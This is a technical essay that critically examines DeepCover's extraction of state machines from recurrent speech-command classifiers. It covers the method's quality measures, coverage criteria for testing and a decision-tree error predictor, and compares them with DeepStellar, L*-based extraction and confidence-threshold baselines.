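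TensorFlow's tutorial trains on 6,400 of its 8,000 clips, so DeepCover almost certainly used the same split. The larger figure matches the size that *Speech Recognition* (2018) gives for the full 30-word collection, so it probably came from there.

The machines summarise 793,600 hidden states from 6,400 clips, about 800 for each command. That is a narrow sample of how people say "stop", which makes the reported accuracy of over 95% on both training and test clips more surprising. In one published run of TensorFlow's tutorial, the convolutional network reached 82% on its test clips after similar training. That demonstration model shrinks each spectrogram to 32 by 32 values, so a recurrent network that uses the full spectrogram may do better. Golshanrad and Faghih don't discuss the difference.

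The calculation also shows that every state in both machines, 25 for the LSTM and 15 for the GRU, is the final state for at least one clip, so no state occurs only at the beginning or middle of a word.

### Whether high scores mean a faithful machine

Golshanrad and Faghih chose the four measures, used them to pick the settings for each method, and then used them to decide which method was best. That may be fair, since they say they tuned the grid methods in the same way. But the search for DeepStellar's grid settings on the GRU can't have been thorough. A grid fine enough to give every clip its own final state would have a Purity and a Richness of 1, and therefore a Goodness of 1, whereas the reported grid had a Goodness of 0.05. If memory or some other limit ruled out finer grids, they don't mention it, and they used a grid with 187,660 states for the LSTM.

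The tenth power is not needed to put DeepCover's GRU machine far ahead of DeepStellar's, because squaring Purity is enough. If Purity were not raised to a power, DeepStellar's machine would score higher, 461 to 418, but its Purity is only 36%, which makes it a poor guide to the labels.

High Purity is fairly easy to achieve, because the output layer calculates the label directly from the final hidden state. Two hidden states that are close together will usually get the same label, so almost any sensible way of grouping neighbours will score well. LDA makes this even easier, since Golshanrad and Faghih fit it to the final hidden states and their labels. It is unclear whether DeepCover itself uses LDA. When they describe the method, they apply K-means directly to the hidden states, but when they describe the experiments, they say that DeepCover first reduces the dimensions with LDA.

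A trivial machine would beat DeepCover on these measures. It would have eight states, one for each command, and assign each hidden state to the command that the output layer would choose if the recording ended there. Its Purity would be 100%, its Richness 6,400 / 8 = 800, its Goodness 800 and its Scale exactly 1. It would more than double DeepCover's best speech score, but it would show only the network's top choice of command at each step, not how the network arrived at it.

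None of the four measures tests whether the machine can predict what the network does next. The formal definition of DeepCover's machine uses the network's own update as the rule for moving to the next state. The program runs the network, finds the cluster that contains the new hidden state and reports that cluster. The machine can't make a wrong prediction because it makes no predictions without the network.

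A developer could use the counted transitions to test how well the machine predicts the network's next state. On clips not used to build the machine, a program would predict the most common next state at each step and record how often it was right. Neighbouring spectrogram rows overlap by half, so the hidden state probably stays in the same cluster for many steps. A rule that always predicts "no change" might therefore be right most of the time, and the machine would have to be more accurate than that rule.

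One reason to expect difficulty is that the Markov chain doesn't record how long the network has been in a state. If the hiss at the start of a word lasts five rows in one clip and 15 in another, the network may respond differently, but both clips can reach the same cluster and receive the same prediction. Another reason is that the LSTM carries two lists of 64 numbers from step to step, and its next hidden state depends on both. Golshanrad and Faghih seem to have recorded only one of the two lists, since they describe the LSTM's state space as having 64 dimensions.

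Another control is to extract a state machine from an untrained network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) did this with transformers, using sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose internal states the experimenter knows, so the extracted states can be compared with the true ones. In the easier setting, an untrained transformer showed nearly the same transitions between states as the trained one, so a tidy pattern of transitions can exist without training. The same could happen with speech, since silence, hiss and vowels may produce activations in different regions even when the network's weights are random. Golshanrad and Faghih didn't run this control, so the transitions they counted may partly reflect the sounds rather than what the network learned about them.

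*Markovian Circuit Tracing* includes another test that would suit a speech classifier. The test replaces one of the network's hidden states with the centre of its cluster and compares the output with the known correct answer. For a recording of "stop", a developer could replace the hidden state at step 60 in this way, let the network finish, and check whether the label is still "stop". If the label often changes, the clusters leave out information the network needs.

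### Automata that check themselves against the network

For some recurrent networks, researchers can extract a state machine with much better evidence that it matches the network. Weiss and colleagues extract a deterministic finite automaton from networks that read strings of symbols and accept or reject them. In this kind of state machine, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Unlike DeepCover's machine, it runs on its own, so researchers can compare its answers with the network's.

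The method uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query takes one string and returns whether the network accepts it, which only requires running the network. An equivalence query takes a proposed automaton and returns either "equivalent" or a string that the automaton and the network classify differently. No practical method is likely to answer equivalence queries exactly, because there are infinitely many strings.

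Weiss and colleagues approximate the check of whether the automaton from L* matches the network by comparing it with a second automaton, built by grouping the network's hidden states. All hidden states start in one group. The program explores the two automata side by side until it finds a string they classify differently, then runs the network on that string. If the automaton from L* was wrong, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the second automaton was wrong, the program splits one group in two. It repeats this until it finds no more differences or time runs out.

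Each split corrects a demonstrated mistake, whereas a grid or a set of K-means clusters is fixed before extraction begins and provides no way to detect that it is too coarse. Actual inputs also justify every state in the final automaton. The researchers point out that agreement between the two machines still doesn't prove that either matches the network. For some networks, the automaton grew beyond 30,000 states.

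Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks that had reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data for simple languages. Some of these networks hadn't learned the intended rule, and the extraction method produced strings that they misclassified. Such strings are stronger evidence of a fault than a Goodness score, because anyone can run the network on them and confirm the error.

L* needs a finite set of symbols, but each row of a speech spectrogram has 129 numbers that can take almost any value. A developer could sort the rows into a few dozen typical sounds and treat each as a symbol, but the automaton would only describe how the network responds to those simplified sounds.

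The rule for splitting groups could transfer more easily. When two recordings have hidden states in the same cluster at step 60, the developer can run the network from each state on the same remaining rows. If the final labels differ, the two states are not equivalent, and the developer should split the cluster. This test requires more runs of the network but no alphabet or true labels.

Golshanrad and Faghih cite work by William Merrill which suggests that LSTMs behave like counter machines, which can keep a running total of any size. A machine with 25 states can't reliably count past 25. This theoretical limit matters less for one-second commands, because the network always stops after 124 steps and never needs an unlimited count. The bigger practical concern is that a small machine may lose counts the network does use, such as the length of a hiss.

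### Extensions beyond recurrent networks

*MARBLE* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) continued DeepStellar's work on recurrent networks. It proposed using an extracted model to measure a network's robustness, meaning how stable its output stays when someone alters the input. More recent projects have applied the construction to large language models, which are transformers and have no recurrent hidden state.

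*ReGA* (2025) extracts a state machine from a language model to check the safety of its text. For each input, it calculates a short list of numbers that describe the model's internal activity in relation to several safety concepts. It then clusters these lists and counts the transitions between clusters, much as DeepCover does with hidden states. A language model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so ReGA doesn't keep separate transitions for each one. Like DeepStellar, it uses a Markov chain that ignores which token came next.

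ReGA's important change is to cluster only the parts of the internal activity that relate to chosen concepts, whereas DeepCover starts from all 64 hidden numbers. A speech developer could try something similar by finding directions in the hidden state that track useful properties, such as whether the word has started or whether the current sound is a vowel.

*ProbGuard* (2025) doesn't use the model's internal activity at all. It monitors AI agents that carry out tasks, and each state is a combination of answers to true-or-false questions that people chose in advance. One example concerns an agent and a stove. If the questions were whether the stove is on and whether anyone is in the kitchen, there would be four possible states, and a person could read each one directly. Users can rule out transitions that make no sense in the situation. ProbGuard estimates the probability of each remaining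 transition and can mark a state as unsafe.

A voice-controlled wheelchair could have a readable state machine of this kind, with states for whether the chair is moving, whether an obstacle is near and which command came last. The machine would also work with a convolutional classifier, so it avoids the main restriction on DeepCover's method. However, it would describe the chair's behaviour rather than the classifier's decision logic. It could show that "go" had arrived in a dangerous situation, but would give no evidence of whether the user said "go".

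### What a person can learn from the machine

An extracted machine is most useful for locating the point in a recording where the network went wrong. Suppose most "stop" clips pass through states 3, 7 and 12, but one that the network mislabels "go" moves from state 7 to state 5 at step 40. If steps are 8 milliseconds apart, that is about 320 milliseconds into the recording. A developer can listen to that part, look for other clips with the same transition, and check whether they share a speaker or a background noise.

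This is easier than comparing 7,936 numbers for each clip, and it could help with short sounds, for which methods that hide parts of a recording gave unstable results. A trace comes directly from the network's hidden states. But it still depends on some arbitrary choices, because k-means can settle on different clusters from different starting centres. Golshanrad and Faghih report only one machine per method for each network, which doesn't show how much the machines vary between runs. If a second run put the change at step 55, the developer would be listening to the wrong sound.

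The state machine can show that the network moved from state 7 to state 5, but not why. Its states are numbered clusters without assigned meanings. A developer might listen to 50 clips that pass through state 7 and name it "after the hiss", but that name is a guess until someone tests it, for example by removing the hiss and checking that the network no longer enters the state. If only 4% of the transitions from state 7 go to state 5, a developer can tell that the move is unusual, but can't tell from the transition probability which sound triggered it.

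A consistent fault can also look normal. If the network learned to recognise "stop" by a hum in the training recordings, clips with the hum will follow a common path and end in a pure state. The machine would accurately represent the network's faulty logic.

Golshanrad and Faghih didn't ask anyone to use their state machines. They argue that a network's state machine explains it without the need for a study of human readers, because state machines are generally considered interpretable. Their paper also has no worked example of a trace explaining why the network misheard a particular command. Researchers could test the traces directly and fairly easily by planting a known fault in a speech classifier, such as a hum that accompanies one command. They could give one group of developers only the recordings and another group the recordings with their traces. If the traces help, the second group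 should find the fault more often or sooner.

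## Measuring how much of the network's behaviour has been tested

An extracted state machine can help with testing even if nobody knows what its states mean. A program can run test recordings through the network, note which states and transitions they reach, and list the ones they miss. If no recording moves the network from state 7 to state 5, the tests give no direct evidence about what the network does after that move. Software engineers call this kind of measure coverage, and a rule for calculating it a coverage criterion.

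### Coverage of ordinary code

Statement coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce, and path coverage is the share of possible routes through the program that they follow. For example, the code that turns a classifier's scores into commands decides whether the top score exceeds a threshold, whether the word differs from the last one reported, and whether enough time has passed. These three yes-or-no decisions have six outcomes and up to eight paths. A tester who only says a single "stop" in a quiet room never produces the outcome "too soon after the last command", and a branch coverage report would show that this outcome is untested.

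Code can have high coverage and still be wrong. If a programmer types the threshold as 0.09 instead of 0.9, one test that scores 0.95 and another that scores 0.05 will still cover both outcomes and give the expected results. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) makes the usual case for coverage measures, that they help developers improve a set of tests even though they can't guarantee the absence of faults.

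Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because every recording runs the same lines of code, including the whole update rule. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons (units that each output one number) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. The 10,000 test images of MNIST covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

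Neuron coverage works poorly for recurrent networks. Each of the 64 numbers in DeepCover's hidden state has 124 chances to exceed the threshold during a single word, and the measure ignores the order in which they do so. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that criteria made for networks without a hidden state don't capture how a recurrent network changes over time. Some researchers have measured these changes directly. One measure in *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a testing tool for LSTMs, tracks how much a value changes in a single step.

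### Coverage of a state machine

Du and colleagues count states and transitions instead of neurons. Three of their criteria are:

- **Basic state coverage:** the share of the states visited in training that the tests also visit.
- **Boundary coverage:** the share of grid cells just outside the training region that the tests visit. The developer chooses how many steps outside to include.
- **Basic transition coverage:** the share of the transitions seen in training that the tests also take.

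The toy machine from the previous section had four states (A, B, C and D) and six transitions. Suppose a developer tests the network with a "stop" whose trace is A B B B and a "go" whose trace is A C C C, and the network labels both correctly. The tests visit three of the four states (A, B and C), so basic state coverage is 75%. They take four of the six transitions (A to B, B to B, A to C and C to C), so basic transition coverage is 67%.

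Golshanrad and Faghih propose six more criteria, which depend only on the state each recording ends in. In the toy example, the tests end in B and C.

| Criterion | What it measures | Toy result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic final state | share of training's final states in which a test ends | B, out of B and D: 50% |
| New final state | share of the machine's other states in which a test ends | C, out of A and C: 50% |
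| Out of boundary final state | number of final states outside the training region | 0 |
| Basic label and final state | share of training's pairs of label and final state that the tests repeat | "stop" in B, out of two pairs: 50% |
| Weighted basic label and final state | the same, with each pair weighted by its number of training recordings | 2/3: 67% |
| Weighted label and final state | sum of 1 / (training recordings + 1) over all pairs the tests reach | 1/3 + 1 = 1.33 |

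The last criterion gives more weight to combinations of label and endpoint that were rare in training. "Stop" in B adds only a third of a point because two training recordings with that label ended in B, while "go" in C adds a full point because no training recording with that label ended in C.

New final state coverage is undefined for DeepCover's own speech machines. Every state in them is already a final state, so there are no "other states" and the formula divides by zero. A recording can end somewhere new on those machines only by leaving the training region, which the out of boundary criterion already counts.

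*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) sets out three properties that any coverage criterion should have. Adding a test must never lower the coverage score, the order of the tests must not affect it, and it should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop. Two of DeepCover's criteria, "out of boundary final state" and "weighted label and final state", have no maximum because test recordings can keep creating new states.

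The out of boundary count may also depend on the order of the tests. Suppose each new state is centred on the point that created it and extends a distance r. Three recordings end at points in a line outside the training region, each 0.8r from the next. If the middle point comes first, its state includes the other two and the count is one. If an end point comes first, the point at the other end is 1.6r away, outside that state, and the count is two. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in NLC, a 2023 criterion that they tested on image classifiers. Its value varied by up to 10.42% when they shuffled the same images.

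### Searching for recordings that reach new states

Coverage can also guide a search for new tests. DeepCruiser, the tool that Du and colleagues built for speech, starts with a queue of ordinary recordings and repeats five steps:

1. Pick a recording from the queue.
2. Alter it in a randomly chosen way, such as adding white noise or changing its pitch, speed or volume.
3. Run the recogniser on the altered copy.
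4. If the transcript differs too much from the expected words, save the copy as a failure.
5. If the transcript is acceptable and the copy increases coverage, add it to the queue so that later changes can build on it.

The tool discards any copy that neither fails nor increases coverage. For a command classifier, step 4 would simply compare the two labels.

If changes accumulate until nobody could understand the recording, a failure is no longer a logic error. DeepCruiser therefore limits the size of each change and allows at most one change to volume, one to speed or pitch, and one to clarity. It treats trimming silence and evening out the loudness as harmless. Du and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are still possible when the original recording is poor, so they checked their 100 starting recordings by hand.

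They ran the loop for 12 hours on version 0.3.0 of DeepSpeech and measured basic state coverage:

| Intervals per direction | Coverage at start | Coverage after 12 hours | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.1% | 43.2% | 17.1 |
| 20 | 20.1% | 40.5% | 20.4 |
| 50 | 12.3% | 36.2% | 23.9 |
| 100 | 5.5% | 28.4% | 22.9 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the tool works better with finer grids, because coverage rose by 416.4% of its starting value on the finest grid and by 65.5% on the coarsest. Most of that difference arises because coverage starts lower on finer grids. The gains are similar in percentage points, and the finest grid gained slightly less than the next finest.

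The experiment also lacks a control. Altering recordings at random for 12 hours, without step 5, would raise coverage too, so we can't tell how much the guidance contributed.

Du and colleagues report the average word error rate of the generated recordings, but not the number of failures the tool found. The error rate was higher with finer grids, which they take as evidence that finer grids expose more errors. A simpler explanation is that finer grids lead to more distorted recordings. On a fine grid, almost any change reaches a new state, so the queue fills with recordings that the tool has already altered, and later changes distort them further. More distorted speech would produce more errors even if the states were unrelated to those errors.

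In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues took 100 recordings that DeepSpeech transcribed perfectly and made 10,000 altered copies. Copies whose traces shared fewer states with the original's tended to have higher word error rates. They infer that raising coverage helps to find errors. But the experiment compared each copy only with its own original, and coverage depends on every recording in the test set. A distorted "stop" can have a completely different trace from its original and still visit only states that other recordings have already reached, in which case it would add an error without raising coverage.

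### DeepCover's test of its criteria

Golshanrad and Faghih tried to show that their criteria identify important regions of the state machine. For each criterion, they generated 1,000 test suites of 1,000 inputs each. The speech inputs were command recordings with changes to speed, pitch or noise. For each suite, they calculated the network's accuracy on all the inputs and on only those that reached the region the criterion covers, such as new final states.

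A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compared the two sets. For any accuracy, say 94%, the test finds the share of each set at or below it. The test statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares at any accuracy. The difference counts as significant if a D at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when both sets came from the same distribution.

The researchers ran this test in ten cases. They extracted state machines from three MNIST networks and two speech networks, using both DeepStellar's method and their own. They included five of DeepStellar's criteria for comparison.

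| Significant cases | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | new final state, basic label and final state, weighted basic label and final state, basic transition, weighted transition |
| 9 of 10 | out of boundary final state, out of boundary state |
| 6 of 10 | basic final state |
| 5 of 10 | basic state |
| 4 of 10 | weighted label and final state |
| 2 of 10 | weighted state |

The paper's text doesn't match these results. It lists basic final state coverage among the consistently significant criteria, although that criterion failed in four cases, including DeepCover's own machine for the speech LSTM. The text also describes the results as mixed for the two criteria that passed nine times out of ten. The perfect score for new final states is puzzling too, because the two speech machines extracted by DeepCover's own method had none to reach. Golshanrad and Faghih may have counted states that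 the test recordings created.

More seriously, a significant difference doesn't show that a criterion helps to find errors, because the test doesn't distinguish between lower and higher accuracy in the covered region. Basic final states are those where training recordings ended, and the network is probably more accurate there. A tester who increased coverage of these states might therefore find fewer errors per recording.

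The number of recordings in the region also affects the test result. Suppose the network is 95% accurate everywhere, and 50 of the 1,000 inputs in each suite reach a certain region. Accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across the full suites and about 3 points across the groups of 50, because the groups are smaller. The two distributions differ by a D of about 0.3, and with 1,000 accuracy figures in each set, a D of about 0.06 is enough for significance. Even a criterion that picked 50 recordings at random from each suite would therefore pass easily.

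Golshanrad and Faghih say they have statistically proven a relationship between the value of their criteria and the network's error rate. To test that claim, they would have to rank the 1,000 suites by coverage and check whether the higher-ranked ones contain more errors. They had the data to do this, since they calculated every suite's coverage. Suite size couldn't have distorted the result, because all the suites are the same size.

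Even that comparison might show little on machines this small. The speech LSTM's machine has 25 states, and an average of 4% of the training clips end in each. In a suite of 1,000 similar recordings, about 40 would end in an average state, so almost every suite of that size would cover all but the rarest states. DeepCover's small machines are easier to read than DeepSpeech's grids with thousands of states, but their coverage figures are less informative because small machines are easier to cover.

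### The dispute over coverage as a guide to faults

Since at least 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether high coverage helps to find faults, mostly in work on neuron coverage in image networks. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier researchers had wrongly credited coverage for the faults they found. Their test generators searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool the network, and that search probably found the faults regardless of coverage. Another paper states its finding in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

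Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the largest of the early tests in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They gave two standard attack methods an extra term that pushes the search towards higher neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 suites of 100 images for eight networks. They then correlated coverage with the attack's success rate for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, both for the same network and attack, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

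The negative results may partly reflect how the researchers made the suites. The search had to fool the network and raise coverage at the same time, and its average success fell from 65% to 35% as they gave coverage more weight. A search that only had to fool the network would probably succeed more often. The results still count against coverage as a target for test generation, since a developer who pursues it faces the same trade-off, but they are weaker evidence against coverage as a measure of tests that developers collected in other ways. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless.

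The measure also depends heavily on its threshold. In their tests, the original images covered an average of 86% of neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75, so a coverage figure means little without the threshold.

Kim and colleagues defend coverage differently, by distinguishing it from the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, one test that exposes a bug usually has lower coverage than a broad set of tests that exposes none, so a weak correlation with faults doesn't by itself make a coverage criterion worthless. They also object that most studies count only adversarial examples as faults, although networks mislabel ordinary inputs too. This objection matters a great deal for a voice-controlled wheelchair, because its user is far more likely to slur a word than to be the target of an attack.

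Kim and colleagues recommend checking coverage criteria against real or planted faults. In a small demonstration with 101 deliberately faulty versions of an image network, the original test images exposed 44, and slightly altered copies, which did not change the network's labels, exposed 46. Researchers could do the same for speech by training some command classifiers on recordings with wrong labels or a hum behind one word, then checking whether high-coverage test suites expose more of these faulty classifiers.

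The most recent comparison, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), extends the dispute to language models. It tested whether inputs that cause errors in transformers add more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. The difference was only 0.32%, so most of the added coverage came from the inputs being new rather than from the errors. The criteria did much better as measures of variety, responding as expected to a wider spread of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and to a wider spread of categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation raised the number of adversarial examples by 4.56% according to the paper's summary, or 3.35% according to its introduction. Both gains are small for models that take so much computing to run.

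Evidence on recurrent and audio models is thinner. *RNN-Test* (2019) reports that state coverage guided the search for adversarial inputs to recurrent networks better than neuron coverage did. This supports counting states, but it isn't evidence about ordinary misheard words. In *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers and speaker-recognition networks. They targeted the neurons that contribute most to changes in the network's error measure when the input changes slightly, rather than aiming for general coverage. Their method found about 1.2 times as many errors from adversarial inputs as earlier methods, and about five times as many errors caused by corrupted training data.

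A direct comparison for command classifiers is hard to find. Until someone publishes one, a wheelchair maker has no good reason to treat 90% state coverage as a sign that its classifier is safe, or to expect that raising coverage to 95% will uncover dangerous errors. Coverage is more useful for checking how varied a test set is. If the test set misses a fifth of the transitions that the training recordings triggered, it lacks some kind of recording, which the developer can then look for.

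### Coverage after release

The same comparison can also check real use of the device against the tests. Before release, the maker saves a list of the states and transitions that the tests reached. In service, the device finds the state at each step of a command and marks any state or transition that isn't on the list. This check doesn't require knowing which word the user said.

For a state machine the size of DeepCover's, this check adds about 3% to the computation. Finding the nearest of 25 cluster centres takes about 1,600 multiplications per step, compared with roughly 49,000 for the LSTM itself. A machine with 25 states has at most 625 transitions, so a record of which ones have occurred fits in 79 bytes. The maker could collect that record without collecting any speech.

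Suppose a new user with slurred speech gives 200 commands a day, and 30 of them end in states that no release test reached. The maker's accuracy figure provides no evidence about those 30 commands. An average across all users could hide this gap, because those states might account for only a tiny share of all commands.

The record shows only that the commands are unfamiliar. The network may still label all 30 correctly, and it may make mistakes in states that the tests reached many times. This would happen if, for example, it recognised "stop" by a background hum present in both the training and the test recordings.

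A simple list also doesn't show whether one test or a thousand reached a state. By the rule of three, even if 30 tests reach a state and all are labelled correctly, the error rate there could still be about 10%. The maker should save the number of tests per state and count states with few tests as gaps. It should also run the release tests on the compressed network that the chip uses, since rounding could move a hidden state across a cluster border and make a familiar command look new.

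Most small devices use convolutional networks, which have no hidden states to track, but their neurons can be checked in a similar way. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes neuron boundary coverage, which records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and counts outputs outside that range. A device could keep this count during use. Golshanrad and Faghih cite a related method by Rossolini and colleagues, which compares neuron activity during use with activity on a trusted dataset and detects adversarial inputs with little extra time or memory. A slurred "stop" may change neuron activity less than a deliberate attack does, so a maker would have to test the method on users' speech before relying on it.

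## Predicting an error as each command arrives

A record of the states that tests reached can help identify unfamiliar commands, but it can't be used to tell how likely a command's label is to be wrong. Golshanrad and Faghih estimate that likelihood with an error predictor, a second model that uses a recording's trace after the network has chosen a label. If the estimated risk is high, the device can respond before carrying out the command.

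### Six features and a decision tree

The predictor reduces each trace to six numbers, called features. The four-state toy machine, built from two recordings of "stop" and one of "go", can illustrate all six. From state A, it moves to A, B or C with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. From B it always stays in B, and from C it stays in C or moves to D with equal probability. Both "stop" recordings ended in B, and the "go" recording ended in D.

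Suppose a user slurs the word "go". The trace is A C B B, and the network labels it "stop".

| Feature | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| New transitions | transitions that no training recording took | C to B: 1 |
| New states | states that no training recording visited | 0 |
| Final state share rate | of the training recordings that ended in this state, the share with the same label | 2 of 2: 100% |
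| Count at final state | the number of those recordings with the same label | 2 |
| Trace probability | the transition probabilities multiplied together | 0.25 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Transitions probability mean | the average of the transition probabilities | (0.25 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.42 |

The path is suspicious, because no training recording moved from C to B, but this recording ends where a "stop" normally ends. If the network had labelled the same trace "go", the share rate and the count would both be zero and the other four features would stay the same.

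The count is useful because a share rate of 100% is weak evidence if only one or two training recordings ended in the state. The mean helps because a single new transition makes the trace probability zero, even if the rest of the path is ordinary. Trace probability can also be very low on real recordings when every transition is likely. If each of the 123 transitions in a one-second clip had a probability of 95%, their product would be only 0.2%.

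The share rate is undefined when a recording ends in a new state, because no training recording ended there and the calculation divides zero by zero. Golshanrad and Faghih don't say what number they use instead.

The features go into a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests. One branch might hold all commands with a share rate below 60% and at least one new transition. If 30% of the training examples in that branch were errors, each new command in that branch is assigned a 30% risk of error. The training procedure picks each test by information gain, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about whether a label is wrong. Golshanrad and Faghih chose a tree because a person can read the tests that led to an alarm, though "share rate below 60%" would mean more to a developer than to the person in the chair.

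### What the AUC measures

To evaluate the predictor, pick one wrong output and one correct output at random. The AUC is the chance that the wrong one has the higher risk score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Golshanrad and Faghih compared predictors built on their own clusters with predictors built on DeepStellar's grid:

| Task | Network | AUC with grid states | AUC with DeepCover's clusters |
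|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands | LSTM | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Speech commands | GRU | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Handwritten digits | LSTM | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits | simple recurrent | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits | GRU | 0.80 | 0.90 |

On speech, using clusters instead of the grid roughly halves the share of pairs in the wrong order, from 15% to 8% for the LSTM and from 13% to 7% for the GRU. The GRU's grid machine had a far lower Goodness than DeepCover's, but its predictor's AUC was only 0.06 lower, so Goodness is evidently a poor guide to how well a machine will predict errors.

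### From an AUC to alarms

An AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a device has to use a single one. For example, one threshold might catch 80% of errors and give a false alarm on 10% of correct outputs. These figures are illustrative, but they fit an AUC of about 0.93 if the risk scores of errors and of correct outputs follow bell curves of equal width. With the same curves, a stricter threshold that gives a false alarm on only 1% of correct outputs would catch about 42% of errors.

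At 200 commands a day, 1,000 commands is five days of use:

| Error rate | Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% false alarms | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 10% false alarms | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 1% false alarms | 21 | 29 | about 10 | 69% |
| 1% | 1% false alarms | 4 | 6 | 10 | 30% |

With the looser threshold and a 1% error rate, only about one alarm in 13 is real. The predictor is as good as before at telling errors from correct outputs, but there are fewer errors to find and almost the same number of correct outputs that can trigger false alarms.

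Golshanrad and Faghih report only AUC. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warn in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that AUC is not ideal when errors are much rarer than correct outputs, so they also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over thresholds. On a network that misread 1.69% of handwritten digits, their detector had an AUC of 0.97 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.48.

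DeepCover reports one AUC per network, which also doesn't separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. If five of the 50 errors in 1,000 commands are "stop" commands labelled "go", a predictor could miss all five and still catch 90% of the errors.

### Where the predictive power comes from

Golshanrad and Faghih list how much each feature contributed to the tree. The final state share rate accounts for 77.7% of the total and the count at the final state for 13.4%, so two features that don't depend on the path account for about 91%. New transitions add 5.0%, the transition mean 1.9%, new states 1.3% and trace probability 0.6%. They give one such list and don't say which network or dataset it applies to.

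Importance scores can understate a feature that overlaps with another, because the tree may use only one of them. Retraining the tree without the path features would test their contribution more directly. If the AUC barely fell, this elaborate part of the method would be unnecessary.

The remaining predictor would be simple, because the share rate and the count depend only on the final state and the label. DeepCover's machine for the speech LSTM has 25 states and the network has eight labels, so there are at most 200 combinations, not counting new states. A developer could replace most of the predictor with a table of up to 200 error rates.

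Another reason to doubt that the state machine is needed is that the share rate may be little more than a coarse version of the gap between the network's scores for two words. If a recording labelled "go" ends in a cluster where most training recordings were labelled "no", its hidden state probably lies near the border between the two words, and the network's scores for them are probably close. The share rate is the same for every "go" that ends in that cluster, while the scores differ from one recording to the next.

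DeepCover never compares its predictor with those scores, and results elsewhere suggest that they would be hard to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained 0.97 on handwritten digits using only the network's highest probability, while DeepCover's figures on the same collection run from 0.87 to 0.92. These results are not directly comparable, because the networks were different and DeepCover's errors may have come from altered images. But using the highest probability also gave 0.96 on a recurrent network, an LSTM that labels the parts of speech in newspaper text.

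### The errors that the tree learned from

Unlike a score threshold, the tree needs examples of the network's mistakes. Golshanrad and Faghih variously describe the source of these examples as a test dataset, the validation dataset, and a generated test suite. The generated suites in their coverage experiments consisted of altered recordings, so most of the mistakes probably came from such recordings, though this isn't clear from the paper.

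If the tree used only unaltered recordings, it had very few errors to learn from. The dataset has 1,600 clips outside the training set, and a network with more than 95% accuracy mislabels fewer than 80 of them. Golshanrad and Faghih give no margins of error, but an AUC of 0.92 from a test on 832 clips with about 40 errors would have a margin of roughly 0.06 either way, which makes the lead over the grid method less secure.

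Altered copies would supply more errors, but they could also make a detector seem better at finding errors than it is. If half the clips in a test were clean, with 5% errors, and half were noisy, with 25% errors, a detector that could only distinguish noisy clips from clean ones would have an AUC of about 0.70. It would have no information about which noisy clips the network got wrong. Copies of one recording could also appear in both the tree's training data and its test data, so the tree would be tested on near-duplicates of clips it had already seen. The paper doesn't say how the researchers divided the copies between the two sets.

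The tree's risk estimates would also be too high once the chair is in use. Suppose 20% of the tree's training examples were errors, but the classifier makes errors on only 1% of real commands. If nothing else changed, a command that the tree rates at 50% would have a true risk of about 4%. AUC wouldn't show this fault because it depends only on the order of the scores. The maker would have to recalibrate the tree on ordinary recordings from the people who use the chair. Nobody has yet run DeepCover's predictor on a deployed device.

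### Thresholds on the network's own score

The simplest alternative to DeepCover's predictor is to predict an error when the network's highest probability falls below a threshold. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) also tests the gap between the two highest probabilities.

An alarm based on a classifier's top probability can work even when errors score high, as long as correct outputs usually score higher. The usual objection to this score is that networks often give wrong outputs a high probability. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) reports that 75% of one image classifier's wrong outputs had a top probability above 70%, and 63% were above 80%, and concludes that the score is unreliable. But in Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, wrong outputs had an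 average top probability of 86%, and the detector still ranked 97% of pairs correctly because the correct outputs usually scored even higher. A threshold of 70% would have been useless there, but one near 99% might have worked well.

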